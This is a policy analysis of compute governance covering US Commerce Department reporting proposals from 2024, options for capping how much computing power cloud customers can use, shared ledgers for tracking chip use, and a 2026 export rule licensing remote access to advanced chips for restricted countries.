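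As an enforcer, a cloud provider cuts off customers who break the rules. It can close an account at any time, and Heim and colleagues suggest it could also withhold a large cluster until the customer proves it has notified the government of its training run. Switching off a particular model is harder, because the provider would have to know which model the customer was running.

Cloud providers are awkwardly placed to enforce rules at the largest sites. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the only user of Amazon's New Carlisle data center, so Amazon might have to cut off the site's only customer to enforce a rule there. Heim and colleagues propose keeping verification separate from enforcement, and other authorities could act on what a provider finds. This seems wise for very large customers, since a provider that stands to lose billions has a reason to give them the benefit of the doubt.

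### The two proposals of 2024

The US government began to give providers some of these roles in 2024. BIS proposed two rules that year, both at least partly to carry out Executive Order 14110, President Biden's October 2023 order on AI. The January proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), dealt with the foreign customers of American cloud companies, and the September proposal dealt with American developers and the owners of large clusters.

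| | January 2024 | September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | US cloud providers and resellers, who must also collect information from their foreign resellers | US companies, other organizations and individuals, about their own activities |
| Trigger | Any foreign customer, for identification; training a large model that could aid cyberattacks, for a report | A training run above 10²⁶ operations, or a cluster above 10²⁰ operations per second with links above 300 gigabits a second |
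| Contents | Customer's name, address, payment details, email, phone and internet addresses; for training, also the existence of the run | Notice of the activity, then answers about training plans, security, who holds the model and safety tests |
| Timing | Identification before an account opens; yearly certification of the provider's procedures; separate reports on training | Every quarter, with answers to BIS's questions within 30 days |
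| Penalty | Civil or criminal, under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act | None stated in the proposal |
| Legal authority | Emergency powers, through Executive Orders 13984 and 14110 | Defense Production Act, at the direction of Order 14110 |

The identification duty in the January proposal had no minimum size and would have covered even free trials. Providers would have collected basic details from every customer to tell which ones were foreign. But if a customer and all its owners were American, the other duties wouldn't have applied. An owner was anyone who held at least 25 percent of the company or had substantial control over it. Five foreign investors with 20 percent each could therefore have escaped identification, unless one of them had substantial control.

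The duty to report training was narrower. A provider would have had to report a foreign customer's training run if it knew about the run, and "knowledge" included being aware that a run was highly probable or deliberately avoiding the facts. BIS left the technical threshold to a later notice, while Order 14110 had set an interim threshold of 10²⁶ operations. BIS would have learned from the report who was training a model, but not what the model could do.

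Resellers would have had to keep similar records. If a provider knew that a foreign reseller hadn't corrected its failings, the provider would have had to end the contract within 30 days. Rules for resellers matter for a licensed facility too, because the licensee may never deal directly with the company that uses its chips.

The January proposal covered customers who rent computing capacity and choose their own software. Someone who only sends prompts to a finished model doesn't fit that description. So, in the case described in the previous section, a company that bought millions of answers from a licensed facility to train its own model elsewhere would probably not have appeared in these records.

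The September proposal relied on companies to report themselves. It kept the cluster threshold of Biden's Order 14110, roughly 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. At 8-bit precision about half as many would reach it, and the text doesn't specify which precision to use. Machines would have counted as one cluster if a chain of fast links joined them, even if they had no direct connection. BIS proposed counting links above 300 gigabits a second, compared with 100 in the order. A network card in a GB200 rack runs at 400 gigabits a second, so the higher figure still wouldn't have excluded the newest clusters.

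A cluster too small to report could still be large enough for a reportable run. Heim and colleagues estimate that 10²⁶ operations would take about 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34 percent utilization. At the H100's rated 16-bit speed, about 38,000 would be enough under the same assumptions. BIS would have learned of such a run from the developer, but the cluster's owner wouldn't necessarily have had to declare the cluster.

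Even at a declared site, BIS might not have been able to connect the report on a cluster with the report on a training run, and an inspector would want to know which run took place on which chips. At Abilene, Oracle would presumably have declared the cluster and OpenAI any large run. The proposed text lists topics that BIS's questions must address, and all of them concern models. Order 14110 also called for each cluster's location and total computing power. BIS could have asked about these, but the proposed text doesn't list them.

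The quarterly schedule was also slow for today's largest sites. On April 15, a company would have reported the activities it planned through October 15. If it decided on a new run the next day, its next notice would not have been due until July 15, and the detailed answers could have arrived a month or more later. By comparison, Colossus 2 could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 38 hours at half its rated speed.

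In *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), BIS described a different purpose for the rule, which was to assess capabilities relevant to defense. The Defense Production Act lets the government collect information about whether American industry can support the military. BIS wanted to know how many companies could build advanced models, whether the models were reliable and secure enough for military products, and what dangerous abilities adversaries might exploit. A list of large training runs, updated every three months, could provide much of that information.

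### Objections from industry

BIS received 21 public comments on a notice from September 2021, when it was first considering how to identify foreign cloud customers. Several of the objections changed the January 2024 proposal.

Most commenters said identity checks would be a burden. Providers had no common practice and normally asked new customers for little more than an email address and a means of payment. Some commenters wanted each company to design checks suited to its own risks. BIS accepted this and set only minimum requirements. It also decided not to require national identification numbers, which it judged too burdensome to verify.

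BIS estimates that the rules would cost the whole industry between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is so wide partly because BIS didn't know how many companies resell cloud services. It counted about 25 main providers, but there could be as many as 1,837 companies if every American telecommunications reseller also sold cloud computing. An employee would need about 20 minutes to check and record one customer's identity, and about 20 minutes to report a training run. This is a trivial expense for a provider that rents out thousands of GPUs, but it would be a heavier burden for a small reseller with many foreign customers.

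Some commenters doubted that the checks would work, since skilled attackers know how to hide their identities. The requirement to identify owners only partly addresses this, because an attacker can also invent an owner. The objection is weaker for AI training, because a company training a large model needs thousands of chips for weeks and has to pay for them, while a hacker may need only one cheap server for a few days.

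Some commenters hoped an exemption would spare companies with good security practices the costs of the rules, while others thought any exemption would defeat the rules' purpose. BIS proposed to exempt providers that ran an approved program to detect and prevent abuse, but those providers would still have had to report large training runs. A safety regulator could also grant exemptions while still requiring these reports, since it could learn little about what a company's customers train from how well the company stops hackers.

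Commenters also argued that the rules shouldn't cover American companies' foreign subsidiaries, and BIS agreed. Excluding them might have left a gap, because a customer could sign up with a subsidiary abroad. However, the proposal still covered American providers' cloud services operated inside the United States. Other commenters warned that foreign customers would move to non-American providers if the US government could block their accounts. BIS said it would weigh the competitive harm before blocking anyone.

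Some commenters wanted assurance that the rules would be consistent with European and Californian privacy law. BIS replied that the information was either unprotected or covered by exemptions. Heim and colleagues report that in 2023 the president's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee also criticized the plan to identify every foreign customer. Heim and colleagues would instead check only the few companies that rent enough chips to build the most advanced models. Privacy laws such as Europe's mainly protect individuals, and a customer spending tens of millions of dollars on a training run can handle some paperwork.

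That answer holds only if the threshold is high. Assuming the same 90 days and 34 percent utilization, only about 380 H100s would be needed to reach 10²⁴ operations. If a regulator adopted the ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose, providers would have to check many start-ups, universities and ordinary companies. Heim and colleagues could no longer say that KYC affects only a handful of rich firms, so the case for it would have to rest on the danger of the training itself.

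The September proposal would have affected far fewer companies. BIS thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds at the time, all of them well-resourced technology companies. It expected them to spend about 5,000 hours a year in total on the reports. BIS asked for comments on how often companies should report, whether the thresholds were right, and how it should store information it called "extremely sensitive". A government file on every advanced model's security would be a valuable target for spies, and a licensing authority would have to protect an even larger file.

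### Reporting without limits

Neither proposal would have limited the amount of computation used in training. A company could have told BIS that it planned a training run of 10²⁷ operations, answered BIS's questions and gone ahead. BIS could have penalized a provider for failing to report a foreign customer's run, but the size of the run wouldn't have been an offense.

The January proposal included one power to refuse service. If a foreign customer had a pattern of using American cloud services for cyberattacks, the Commerce Secretary could have barred it from opening or keeping accounts, or set conditions on them. The Secretary could have done the same to customers throughout a country if enough attacks came from there. But providers would have had at least 180 days to comply, and the Secretary could have used this power only in response to past attacks, not to the training of a powerful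 model. Heim and colleagues point out that the government had no explicit authority to make a provider stop a foreign customer from training a model that someone might misuse later.

Reports would still help a regulator with real powers. It could use them to choose which customers to inspect, and it could use a provider's records to catch a developer that had understated its training. A government could also use the records to cap each customer's computing power, but it would have to set the cap in law.

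### What survived the end of Order 14110

The two proposals were still drafts when President Trump revoked Order 14110 in January 2025. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in an archive of AI laws, described the September proposal as not yet final as of November 2024. Neither proposal appears to have become a final rule as of late 2026, so neither seems to be binding.

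Revoking Biden's Order 14110 affected only part of the January proposal. The reports on foreign training runs and the duties of foreign resellers came from that order, so BIS was no longer under instruction to require them. The duty to identify foreign customers came from Executive Order 13984, which Trump had signed on January 19, 2021, the day before his first term ended. The revocation didn't cancel that order, so BIS could still finish this part of the proposal, along with the power to block accounts linked to cyberattacks.

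The instruction behind the September proposal was also revoked, but BIS's power to require the reports is older. It comes from the Defense Production Act, which BIS also uses for many other industry surveys. In January 2024, without waiting for a new rule, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies developing advanced models. A later administration could probably order regular reports again without new legislation, as long as Congress keeps the act in force.

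BIS has since turned from reporting to licensing, but the cloud licence in its November 2026 rule applies only to customers from embargoed countries. American developers, whom the September proposal would have covered, don't need permission under that rule to train a model of any size in the United States.

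## How cloud providers would cap each customer

An allocation cap would go further than reporting by limiting how much computing power one customer may use, either at one time or in total over a period. Before releasing chips, a cloud provider would identify the customer, add up all the computing power the customer controls, and compare the total with the customer's allowance. It would then grant or refuse the request and keep a record of the decision for the regulator.

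Suppose the cap is 325 H100-equivalents at one time. A company rents 150 in Oregon, and its subsidiary rents 120 in London. If the subsidiary asks for 100 more, the total would be 370, so the provider could release only 55. The provider would record who asked, who owns the company, which chips it already had and why the other 45 were withheld. The company would also need a way to appeal, in case the provider had mistakenly counted another customer's chips toward the company's total.

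A cap would limit every customer, including those whose identity nobody doubts. Most published proposals don't go this far. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, would have providers count each customer's chip-hours, with warnings at levels such as 50 and 80 percent of a threshold. At the threshold, a provider would cut off any customer that hadn't passed an identity check. Customers that had passed could continue unless they were on a US blacklist. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) similarly proposes that providers refuse large amounts of computing power to unverified users.

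### The quotas that providers already apply

Cloud providers already limit their customers for commercial reasons. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sets default quotas for every new account, and requests that would exceed a quota fail, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 service quotas*. Google Cloud says its quotas protect other users from unforeseen spikes in usage. Microsoft's *Check vCPU quotas* distinguishes a quota, which is permission to use a certain number of machines, from capacity, which is the machines available. A legal cap would also limit permission, and the software to enforce one already exists.

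The harder part is adding up what a customer has. Providers set most quotas for an account or a project, and one customer can have many of each:

| Existing limit | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, machines on demand | Virtual processors in one region | Other regions and reserved blocks |
| AWS, reserved blocks | Servers on any one date, across all accounts in an organization | Machines on demand |
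| Google Cloud | GPUs of each model in a region, and GPUs of all models in all regions | The customer's other projects |
| Microsoft | Virtual processors in a region, in total and by type of machine | The customer's other subscriptions |

Google Cloud says a customer's usage in one project generally doesn't reduce its quota in another. Microsoft is a partial exception because it lets customers share one quota across several subscriptions, according to its *Azure quota groups reference*. Microsoft offers this grouping as a convenience, but a legal cap would have to make it compulsory.

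The units would have to change too. AWS and Microsoft count virtual processors (vCPUs), which are shares of a server's ordinary processors and a poor guide to its AI chips. In an example from AWS's *How do I request a vCPU service quota increase*, a customer swaps two older servers for one with Nvidia's B200 chips. The old pair and the new server each use 192 vCPUs, so they count equally against the quota, although the new server is much faster. A legal cap would need a unit such as H100-equivalents or TPP, which is the unit in the only existing US threshold for rented computing power.

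Providers also tend to raise quotas as a customer's usage grows. AWS asks customers who want a higher quota to describe their use case, and Google says that a project's quotas may rise as it uses the service more. Providers have good reason to grant these increases, because they earn more when a reliable customer expands. Under a legal cap, they would most often have to refuse their heaviest users.

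AWS's limit on reserved blocks is the closest thing to a cap on a whole customer. According to AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML*, a customer can reserve up to 64 servers (512 GPUs) in one block, and an organization can have at most 256 servers (2,048 GPUs) in blocks on any one date across all its accounts. But blocks don't count against the quota for on-demand machines, so an organization could have those as well.

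This limit is far too high to enforce the training ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose. A block can last up to 182 days, according to AWS's *How Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks work*. In that time, 512 H100s at 40 percent utilization could perform 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. In 2023, Heim and Egan observed that customers usually had to negotiate with a provider to get more than 512 chips, so a forbidden run could use few enough chips that it would not usually have required negotiation then.

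Reservations would make a cap easier to enforce, because the provider knows the size and length of the booking before it starts. It could calculate the maximum training the booking allows and refuse anything over the cap in advance. Providers also routinely cut customers off. AWS starts shutting down any machines still running in a reserved block 30 minutes before the reservation ends, to prepare them for the next customer.

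Reservations would also slow changes to the cap. Customers can book up to eight weeks ahead, so if the regulator lowered the cap but honored existing bookings, some customers could keep their old allowance for 238 days. In that time, the computation needed for a given capability would fall by about half at the rate of progress Scher and colleagues cite. The law would have to let providers cancel bookings and assign the cost of doing so.

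### Capacity at one time and total use

A cap on capacity at one time is the simpler kind, because it works like today's quotas. The provider only has to know what the customer is using now. But a customer with a small cluster can keep training for longer, as these times at 40 percent utilization show:

| H100-equivalents at one time | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years |
| 100 | 293 days |
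| 325 | 90 days |
| 1,000 | 29 days |
| 2,048 | 14 days |

A cap of 325 would therefore make a forbidden run take three months, but couldn't stop it. The delay would help somewhat by giving inspectors more time to find the run.

A cap on total use fits a ceiling on training better because both limit the amount of computation. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that providers calculate each customer's total from their usage records, check it against the hours they billed, and report the totals twice a year to BIS or an accredited auditor. These reports would reveal violations only after they happened, so to enforce a cap, the provider would need to keep a running total and check it before releasing more chips.

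Utilization again makes the total uncertain. At 40 percent utilization, 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 702,000 H100-hours. If the regulator allowed that many hours, a customer who trained at 8-bit precision with the same utilization could do twice as much computation. A cautious regulator could assume that every chip runs at its full 8-bit speed all the time. The allowance would then be only 140,000 H100-hours, or 65 chips for 90 days, and an ordinary customer would run out after doing a fifth of the permitted computation. The provider could measure actual use with the chips' built-in counters, but customers might be able to disguise some of it.

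The regulator would also have to choose how often each customer's allowance renews. If it never renewed, every customer would eventually run out. A lab that ran 33 H100s around the clock at 40 percent utilization would use up an allowance of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than two and a half years, even if it never trained a large model.

An annual allowance of 5 × 10²³ FLOP, half the ceiling, seems safer if it is a rolling limit that counts the previous 365 days. If the allowance instead renewed every January 1, a customer with 2,048 H100s could use one year's allowance in the last week of December and the next year's in the first week of January, reaching the ceiling in two weeks. With a rolling limit, reaching it would take at least a year.

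A cap on total use that renews each year also only delays a patient customer, since a yearly total of 5 × 10²³ FLOP is about what 40 H100s can do running continuously. But it would let an honest customer use 1,000 chips for two weeks and none for the rest of the year, which suits many research projects better than a permanent limit of 40. The regulator could apply both kinds of cap, and the limit on simultaneous use would give inspectors time to react.

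To stop a slow run altogether, the provider would have to know whether a customer was still training last year's model, which billing records can't show. The regulator could require customers to declare any run that continued into a new period, and inspectors could check some declarations by recomputing part of the training.

Warnings would also have to suit the size of the cluster. With an allowance of 10²⁴ FLOP, a customer using 2,048 H100s would reach the 80 percent warning about three days before the limit, while one using 10,000 would reach it 14 hours before. A provider that needs a person to review each case could easily fail to act in 14 hours, so the largest customers would need automatic cut-offs or earlier warnings.

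### Different allowances for different customers

No single cap can suit every customer. The service described earlier, which handles a trillion tokens a day, needs between 7,800 and 17,000 H100s, or 24 to 52 times as many as a cap of 325 would allow. It would also use up a total allowance of 10²⁴ FLOP in five days. If the regulator raised the cap for all customers to fit this service, anyone could rent enough chips to exceed the ceiling within days.

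One remedy is to give each customer separate allowances for training and inference. Providers can partly tell the two apart without reading any data. Heim and Egan point out that an inference service sends text to many different internet addresses and may be quieter at night, while a training cluster exchanges little data with the outside world. A provider could also supply the inference allowance only in small groups of chips, with slow links between the groups, so that a customer who lied about its purpose would get chips poorly suited to a large training run. Reinforcement learning mixes the two uses, so the regulator would have to count all of it as training or give it its own allowance.

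Another remedy is a permit that would set out how much computing power a named company may use, for what purpose, at which sites and until when. Heim and colleagues suggest in *Governing Through the Cloud* that providers could pause a training run if its computation exceeded the limit in the developer's current approvals. They think the government would first need to write formal rules for who gets access to computing power at a given scale, divide responsibilities between itself and the providers, and set up official channels for communicating with them.

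Permits would also favor established companies, as critics say licenses generally do, because a new company would have to ask for thousands of chips before it had any customers. Published criteria and a deadline for each decision would help new companies. The regulator could also let a new service's allowance grow automatically with its measured traffic.

The third option is a higher cap for customers who accept more monitoring. A company that stayed below the basic cap would have only its identity and bill checked. To use more, it might accept sensors on its chips or let inspectors recompute a sample of its work. A hospital that couldn't share patient data could probably do much of its research under the basic cap. But mainly small customers would keep their privacy, and the companies with the most valuable secrets would have to reveal the most. This is still fairer than inspecting everyone,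 because a customer with 17,000 chips could do far more harm than one with 17.

These remedies work better together. A large AI service could get a permit for 10,000 chips in small groups with slow links, plus a small training allowance, if it accepted sensors. The provider would check each request against the permit and wouldn't have to judge whether the service deserved that many chips.

### Subsidiaries and resellers

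Customers could multiply their allowances by opening accounts under different names. Heim and Egan would expose shell companies by having know-your-customer checks cover key personnel as well as owners. The cap would also need a rule for combining accounts, and the simplest would count all use by companies under common control against one allowance.

The cap's effect depends heavily on how it defines control. BIS's January 2024 proposal treated anyone with at least 25 percent of a company as an owner. If the cap used that test, ten unrelated start-ups with the same investor might have to share one allowance. If it required a majority stake, a developer could set up ten companies, keep 49 percent of each and get ten allowances. A second test would prevent most of this evasion by also treating companies as one customer if they work on the same model or share code, data or senior engineers.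 The provider couldn't check all of that, so customers would have to declare it and face penalties for false statements.

Resellers need a different rule. A reseller would reach the cap after serving a few customers if everything it rents counted as its own use, but exempting resellers would let anyone escape the cap by becoming one. The rule could count each chip-hour toward the cap of the final user the reseller names, and count any hours without a verified user toward the reseller's own cap. A reseller could then grow to any size if it verified its users, but would soon reach its cap if it didn't. In a chain of resellers, each would have to pass the user's identity up to the provider that controls the machines.

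### Several providers and many small sites

Large developers already legitimately rent from more than one company. Anthropic uses Amazon's New Carlisle data center and SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, and OpenAI uses sites owned by Oracle and Microsoft. If each provider applied the cap separately, these customers would get a separate allowance from each one.

Heim and colleagues argue that a high threshold makes it impractical to evade the cap by splitting work among providers. A new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much computation as the last. If the threshold is just above what today's models need, a developer would have to split the next generation's work among more than ten providers to stay below it at each one, and few providers have enough chips for work on that scale.

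That argument was made for a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and it is much weaker at 10²⁴, where ten providers would each need to supply only about 33 H100s for 90 days. Heim and Egan estimated in 2023 that 10²⁶ operations would cost at least $350 million at $5 per GPU-hour, so 10²⁴ would cost about $3.5 million, which many start-ups could pay. At the lower threshold, the cap would have to apply to the customer's total across all providers, so someone would have to keep a shared ledger.

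Even a complete ledger would not include chips that the customer owns and runs outside any licensed facility. Twenty-one sites with 16 H100s each would have 336 chips, enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 87 days if slow connections between the sites caused no delay. Training would take longer in practice, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on machines spread across continents. Training a model of that size on a trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10²² FLOP, which is well below the ceiling but six times the level at which the draft treaty requires approval.

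The same paper cites a more general objection from Mueller, who argues that AI computing is just distributed computing, and that controlling it would require unrealistic control over the whole computing infrastructure. He is probably right that no regulator could watch every machine. It is also unclear whether training over slow connections can keep up with the most advanced models. That uncertainty is less reassuring if the ceiling is low, because a violator could exceed it without matching those models.

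*The Closing Window* (2026) lists several ways to respond if such training becomes dangerous. Governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, as the draft treaty does. If that weren't enough, they could lower the number of chips a site may have without monitoring. Internet service providers could look for suspicious data transfers, although a skilled adversary might disguise them. Intelligence agencies could search for hidden projects. Each step after the memory limit would be more intrusive, and a lower chip threshold would bring many more universities and small companies under supervision.

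A less intrusive addition to the cap could require sellers to report who bought AI chips, and count the chips a customer owns toward the same allowance as any it rents. A company with 336 H100s at 21 sites would then be over a cap of 325, even though each site was small enough to be legal. This wouldn't catch smuggled chips, chips sold before the rule took effect, or 21 separate owners who secretly worked together.

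### Who would keep the ledger

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* concludes that providers would probably need a platform for sharing information, but leaves open who would run it. The choice matters because its records of customers' chip use would be commercially valuable. If a company's use rose from 500 chips to 5,000, a competitor who saw the records could guess that it was preparing a new model. Amazon, Google and Microsoft build AI models themselves, so they compete with some of their own customers. Providers could also break antitrust law by sharing customer data with each other.

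Heim and Egan suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two parties find which names appear on both their lists without revealing the others. A provider would learn only that a customer near its threshold was also using a lot of computing power elsewhere. This protects customers' privacy well, but it works only if both providers record the customer under the same identity. A developer that used a different subsidiary with each provider wouldn't produce a match, so the providers would have to establish common ownership first.

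Sharing only the names of customers near their limit would also miss some violations. A customer using 30 percent of its allowance at each of four providers would exceed the cap by 20 percent without triggering even a 50 percent warning. To catch every violation across 25 providers, roughly the number of main ones that BIS counted, each would have to report any customer using more than a twenty-fifth of the allowance. Under a cap of 325 H100s, that threshold would be 13, so the ledger would list almost everyone who rented two eight-chip servers.

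A government agency could hold the ledger instead. Heim and Egan favor one-way reporting from companies to the government for below-threshold use, partly because companies then don't see each other's data. Before releasing chips, a provider would send the agency the customer's identity and the amount requested, and the agency would approve or refuse the request. The agency would have to count the amount against the customer's cap as soon as it approved the request, or two providers asking at the same time could both get approval for amounts that together exceed the cap. A refusal would still reveal to the provider that the customer had chips elsewhere, but not where or how many.

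The agency would see all the data in the ledger, so it would know which companies were growing, which foreign firms relied on American chips and, from the timing, perhaps when a new model was coming. Customers abroad might not want the US government to know this. An accredited auditor could hold the ledger instead and tell the government only about violations, but someone would have to supervise the auditor, and a court or an intelligence agency might still be able to demand the data.

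Providers in different countries would create the same problem on a larger scale. A customer could use its full allowance in the United States and again in Malaysia unless the two ledgers were connected. Under the draft treaty, the Coalition Technical Body could connect them, but the United States and China would be reluctant to show each other their leading companies' plans. National agencies could instead exchange only the identities and totals of customers active in more than one country. For most customers, a national ledger held by a government agency seems the most workable start, because the agency could check a customer's total before the provider releases the chips.

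### Developers that own their facilities

A cap on customers does little at a data center with a single main user, such as Meta at Prometheus or Anthropic at New Carlisle. A cap of 325 H100-equivalents would let Anthropic use only 0.04 percent of New Carlisle. To keep the site open, the regulator would have to give Anthropic an allowance about as large as the whole data center, so the cap would not restrict its use.

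The licence for such a site would have to include the limit on training. New Carlisle could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 51 minutes at 40 percent utilization, so inspectors would have to use the methods described earlier to account for almost all of its chip-hours.

An owner could still record its own research teams' chip use as if they were customers. Each team would have an allowance, and the software that assigns the chips would refuse requests above it. These records would help inspectors decide which teams to question. But the company's managers would control the software and could override it whenever a project was important enough.

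Cloud providers that partner closely with an AI developer are only slightly more independent than developers that run their own data centers. Heim and colleagues note that a developer and its provider both profit from rapid progress in AI, so they have an unusually strong reason to collude on false reports. They compare developers that run their own data centers to corporations that run their own banks, which pose a similar problem for regulators. For these companies, they suggest direct inspections, protection for whistleblowers, and rules that keep providers independent enough of their customers. Compliance could be a condition of keeping an operating licence or getting new chips. Antitrust law might also limit the partnerships that create the strongest incentives to cheat.

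Whatever the regulator allows a developer at its own site should count toward the same total as the chips the developer rents. Otherwise, a developer that had used up its training allowance at its own site could rent 325 chips from a cloud provider and continue training there, appearing to be a new customer.

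## The US licence requirement for renting out large amounts of computing power

The only binding US threshold for rented computing power is in the BIS rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, in force since November 19, 2026. A data center abroad can generally serve Chinese customers without a licence up to a fixed amount of chip capacity, above which the chips need a US licence.

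BIS issued the rule because Chinese companies that couldn't legally buy the most advanced chips were renting them in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Singh in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

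### Which data centers need a licence

The rule adds section 744.24 to the export regulations. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data center if it knows that the data center provides, or will provide, certain companies with access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". Aggregate TPP is the total TPP of all the chips in a group. The requirement also covers servers that contain the chips, and related software and technology.

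The restricted companies are those headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. There are 22 such countries, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026). Hong Kong counts as part of China, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company is therefore also restricted.

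The licence requirement can apply to data centers in any foreign country, but not in the United States. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that chips in an American data center have never been exported, so renting them out doesn't trigger the requirement. A Chinese company could rent 10,000 H100s in Texas without this licence, although other restrictions might apply.

The licence requirement seems to cover every advanced chip sent to such a data center, including chips meant for other customers. An operator that exceeded the threshold for its Chinese customers might need a licence to replace a broken GPU that it rents to a German customer. This lets BIS control the supply of advanced chips to the whole site, even though it is concerned about only some of the customers.

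### What 12 million TPP can train

National Law Review calculates that it takes 758 H100s, or 95 servers with eight each, to exceed the threshold. With newer Nvidia hardware, 334 B200 chips or five GB200 NVL72 racks would be enough. Five racks draw about 600 kilowatts, so the new rule applies to much smaller operations than the data centers above 10 megawatts that BIS advised exporters to look at closely in May 2025.

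Dividing the threshold by 16 gives the total speed at 16-bit precision:

12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion FLOP/s

At 40 percent utilization, a customer gets 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s from a cluster at the threshold.

| Size of training run (FLOP) | Time at the threshold |
|---|---|
| 10²⁴, the ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose | 39 days |
| 3 × 10²⁴, their estimate for DeepSeek-V3 | 116 days |
| 10²⁵ | 13 months |
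| 10²⁶, the reporting threshold in Biden's order | 10.6 years |

The threshold is low enough to keep a restricted company from training the largest models at one foreign data center without a licence, but the company could still train a model comparable to DeepSeek-V3 there in about four months. The threshold would be far too high for a regulator who wanted to enforce a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, since it is 47 times the draft treaty's threshold of 16 H100s.

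The rule doesn't distinguish between training and inference, apart from one exclusion for recommender systems. A cluster at the threshold could handle only 5 to 10 percent of the trillion tokens a day that the example service described earlier processes. A Chinese company that wanted to run a popular chatbot abroad would therefore need a licence long before it had enough chips to train a frontier model in a reasonable time. This suits a government that wants to limit China's use of AI as well as its training of models, but not a safety regulator who wants to keep ordinary services running.

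### Whether customers count separately or together

Suppose ten unrelated Chinese start-ups each rent 100 H100s from the same data center. If the threshold applies to each customer, none of them is near it. If it applies to all restricted customers together, they have 1,000 H100s and the data center needs a licence.

The rule doesn't clearly settle which reading is right, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes BIS as counting the access that restricted "companies" receive, which suggests a combined total. The rule also uses the plural. The combined reading is more likely, and a cautious operator would follow it until BIS clarifies the point.

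On either reading, the threshold applies to how much computing power one data center or a group of linked ones supplies, not to how much one customer has in total. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators, and none of them would need a licence if it had no other restricted customers. The company would have 7,000 H100s, more than nine times the threshold. To stop this, BIS would need the kind of shared ledger described in the previous section.

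The rule counts linked data centers together, so operators can't avoid the threshold just by spreading a customer's chips over several of their own sites. A digital connection is enough to link sites. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) quotes the definition, which covers sites that use networks to "share resources, balance workloads, and replicate data as a unified whole".

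That is a much broader test than the ones in other proposals. The draft treaty counts links above 25 gigabits a second, and BIS's reporting proposal of September 2024 counted links above 300. The new definition is based on what the sites do together, so an operator can't escape it by installing slightly slower cables. The drawback is that many of the big cloud companies' foreign data centers might count as one, because these companies routinely copy data and shift work between sites. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects the definition to be technically hard to apply and advises companies to document their method.

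It is also unclear whether sites count as linked if the customer connects them. The company with 7,000 H100s might join its ten clusters over the internet to train one model, and each operator might not know about the other nine.

### What a supplier has to find out

A supplier needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the restricted use. As in BIS's January 2024 proposal, knowledge includes awareness that the use is highly probable. BIS has made it much harder to claim ignorance, because a supplier that does so must get information from the foreign data center about how it checks its customers and be able to give that information to BIS.

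The data center must check both direct and indirect ownership or control. BIS wants to stop companies from avoiding the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs", as quoted in National Law Review. Holland & Knight thinks this may widen "ultimate parent" to include anyone who controls a company without owning most of it. A start-up in Singapore with a Chinese founder and mostly American investors could be a difficult case.

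If a data center can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes the supplier knows about a restricted use. The supplier then has to resolve the doubt before it ships anything.

A safety regulator could copy this presumption. Operators need a steady supply of new chips, so a chipmaker can insist on seeing their records more easily than a foreign government can. Nvidia did something similar before the rule came out, telling data center operators in early November that at least 51 percent of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole*. But a chipmaker earns money from every sale, so it has little reason to look for problems beyond what the law requires.

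### Customers' customers

A restricted company could try to use an intermediary to avoid the rule. The rule therefore also covers a data center's unrestricted customer if that customer trains AI models for a restricted company, takes part in training them or provides that company with models. The rule's term for AI is "Super Intelligence".

Suppose a Malaysian software company rents 1,000 H100s in Japan to train a model for a company in Shanghai. The Japanese data center has no direct Chinese customers, but it or its chip supplier still needs a licence if it knows what the chips are for. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out that, to find out how their chips are used, data centers may have to rewrite their contracts so that customers disclose whom they serve.

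"Providing" a model is the vaguest of the three activities. It clearly includes handing over a finished model, and it might include letting a Chinese company send prompts to a model that stays in Japan. If it does, many AI services with business customers in China could bring their data centers under the rule.

### Chips that are already installed

The requirement can also apply years after the chips arrive. BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a restricted one as a "transfer (in-country)", which needs authorization just as a new shipment does.

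If a data center in Japan rents 700 of its 2,000 H100s to a Chinese company, the operator needs a licence before agreeing to rent the company another 100, even though the chips stay in the same racks. The operator is responsible even if someone else imported the chips. WilmerHale finds no exception for foreign data centers that American companies run.

Suppliers have to warn their customers about the licence requirement when they ship chips without a licence, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators can't rely on the usual allowance for foreign-made products with a small share of American parts, so a foreign-built server with Nvidia chips is still covered. BIS can also notify a particular company that it needs a licence for specified items, without waiting for a general rule.

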